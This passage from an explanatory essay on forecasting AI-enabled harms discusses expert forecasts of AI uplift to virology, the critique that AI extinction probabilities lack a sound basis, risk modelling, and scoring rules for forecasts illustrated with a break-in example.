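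A world in which AI matches top virologists by early 2026 probably also has faster AI progress in general, and the experts may have raised their forecasts partly for that reason. A conditional forecast like this therefore isn't an estimate of what the test result would cause.

Most participants expected AI to reach that level on the virology test only after 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute found that OpenAI's o3 had already reached it by April 2025. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports the institute's later survey of a different group of 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. Yet their median forecast for 2028 was only 0.3%. The drop from 1.5% may reflect the change of participants, but people may also find a benchmark result less alarming once it has happened.

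The 77 participants also predicted the results of the laboratory trial with novices. Their median forecast was that 27% of the people with AI and 12% of the internet-only group would complete the core tasks. The actual results were 5% and 7%. The superforecasters came closest, with forecasts of 16% and 8%, and the virologists were furthest off, with 40% and 30%, though the groups were small.

After learning the results, 26 of the 65 people who answered a second survey lowered their forecast of a large outbreak, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. They also considered a hypothetical repeat of the trial in 2026 in which 25% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 5% of the internet group. That fivefold difference would raise their median to 0.7%, roughly double the 0.3% they forecast before learning the results.

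Medians also don't show how much the participants disagreed. In the first survey, a quarter of them put the risk at 0.005% or lower and a quarter put it at 1% or higher, at least a 200-fold difference.

### Whether such probabilities have a sound basis

Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that governments shouldn't rely on estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction. They say a forecaster can justify a probability with past cases or a reliable theory. Insurers have records of similar drivers, and astronomers can estimate the risk of a large asteroid impact from physics and thousands of small impacts. Forecasts of extinction from AI have neither basis, so they are guesses, and governments need a better reason than that to restrict people's freedom.

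Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good track record doesn't solve this, because scores barely penalise someone who exaggerates rare risks. They imagine a forecaster who is perfect except that she never gives a probability below 1%. If the questions cover events of every probability, it would take around 100 million forecasts to show that she is worse than a perfect forecaster under a common scoring rule.

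That number is so high because most of those questions don't test forecasts of rare events. If she gave each of 300 independent rare events a 1% chance and none happened, that would already be good evidence that 1% was too high. But nobody has 300 independent forecasts of biological catastrophe to score, and skill at forecasting other rare events may not carry over.

Their objection is much weaker against the break-in forecast. Companies and police can count break-ins every year, though imperfectly, and Narayanan and Kapoor themselves support forecasts of benchmark results and economic effects. The objection applies more strongly to the 0.3% estimate for a biological catastrophe, because there are few relevant past cases and the 200-fold disagreement is what one would expect if people were guessing.

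The usual reply is that a forecast with explicit inputs can be checked and revised piece by piece. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) recommends that forecasters set out each step from the model's ability to the harm, state their uncertainty, and update the estimate as new test results and incidents come in. The laboratory trial shows that this can work. Participants had forecast how much AI would help novices, and many lowered their forecasts after the trial showed that those forecasts were far too high.

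This reply is right about the measurable inputs. It doesn't help with the share of capable people who would attack, which no trial can test and which could change the result by a factor of a hundred. A government could reasonably use such a model to compare safeguards or decide what to measure next, while giving little weight to the final probability.

### Scoring a forecast

A forecaster should fix the terms of a forecast before the period it covers begins. For break-ins, these include the harm threshold, the source of the counts and the date on which the count becomes final, since victims often discover break-ins late. Otherwise, a change in reporting could make a bad forecast look accurate.

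The forecast should include a range as well as a single number. One standard rule scores a 90% range by its width plus 20 times the distance by which the result falls outside it. Lower scores are better. Suppose one forecaster predicts 190 to 210 break-ins and another predicts 100 to 400. If there are 205, the first scores 20 and the second scores 300. If there are 240, the first scores 620 and the second still scores 300. The rule rewards a narrow range only if the forecaster has good reason for it. Parry and colleagues used a rule with a similar purpose to rank their participants on 12 questions with known answers.

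Forecasters should also predict the expected number of events, not only the chance of at least one. Hunter considers two equally likely futures, one with a 10% chance of at least one flood and the other with a 90% chance. The average chance is 50%, which would normally correspond to 0.69 expected floods, but the average number of floods across the two futures is 1.2 because the worse future often has several.

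A forecast's score means little without a baseline. A forecast of AI's effect on break-ins should at least do better than repeating last year's count or extending the trend of the past few years. A conditional forecast can only be scored if its condition comes true, so it helps to include some conditions that are likely to be met soon.

Finally, each input needs its own score, because errors can cancel out. Suppose break-ins reach 200, as the worked example predicts, but the time horizon has doubled only twice and criminals have made about 2,550 attempts instead of 1,500. The forecast total would be right, but the forecaster would have overestimated the growth in capability and badly underestimated the growth in attempts, so next year's forecast would probably be wrong.
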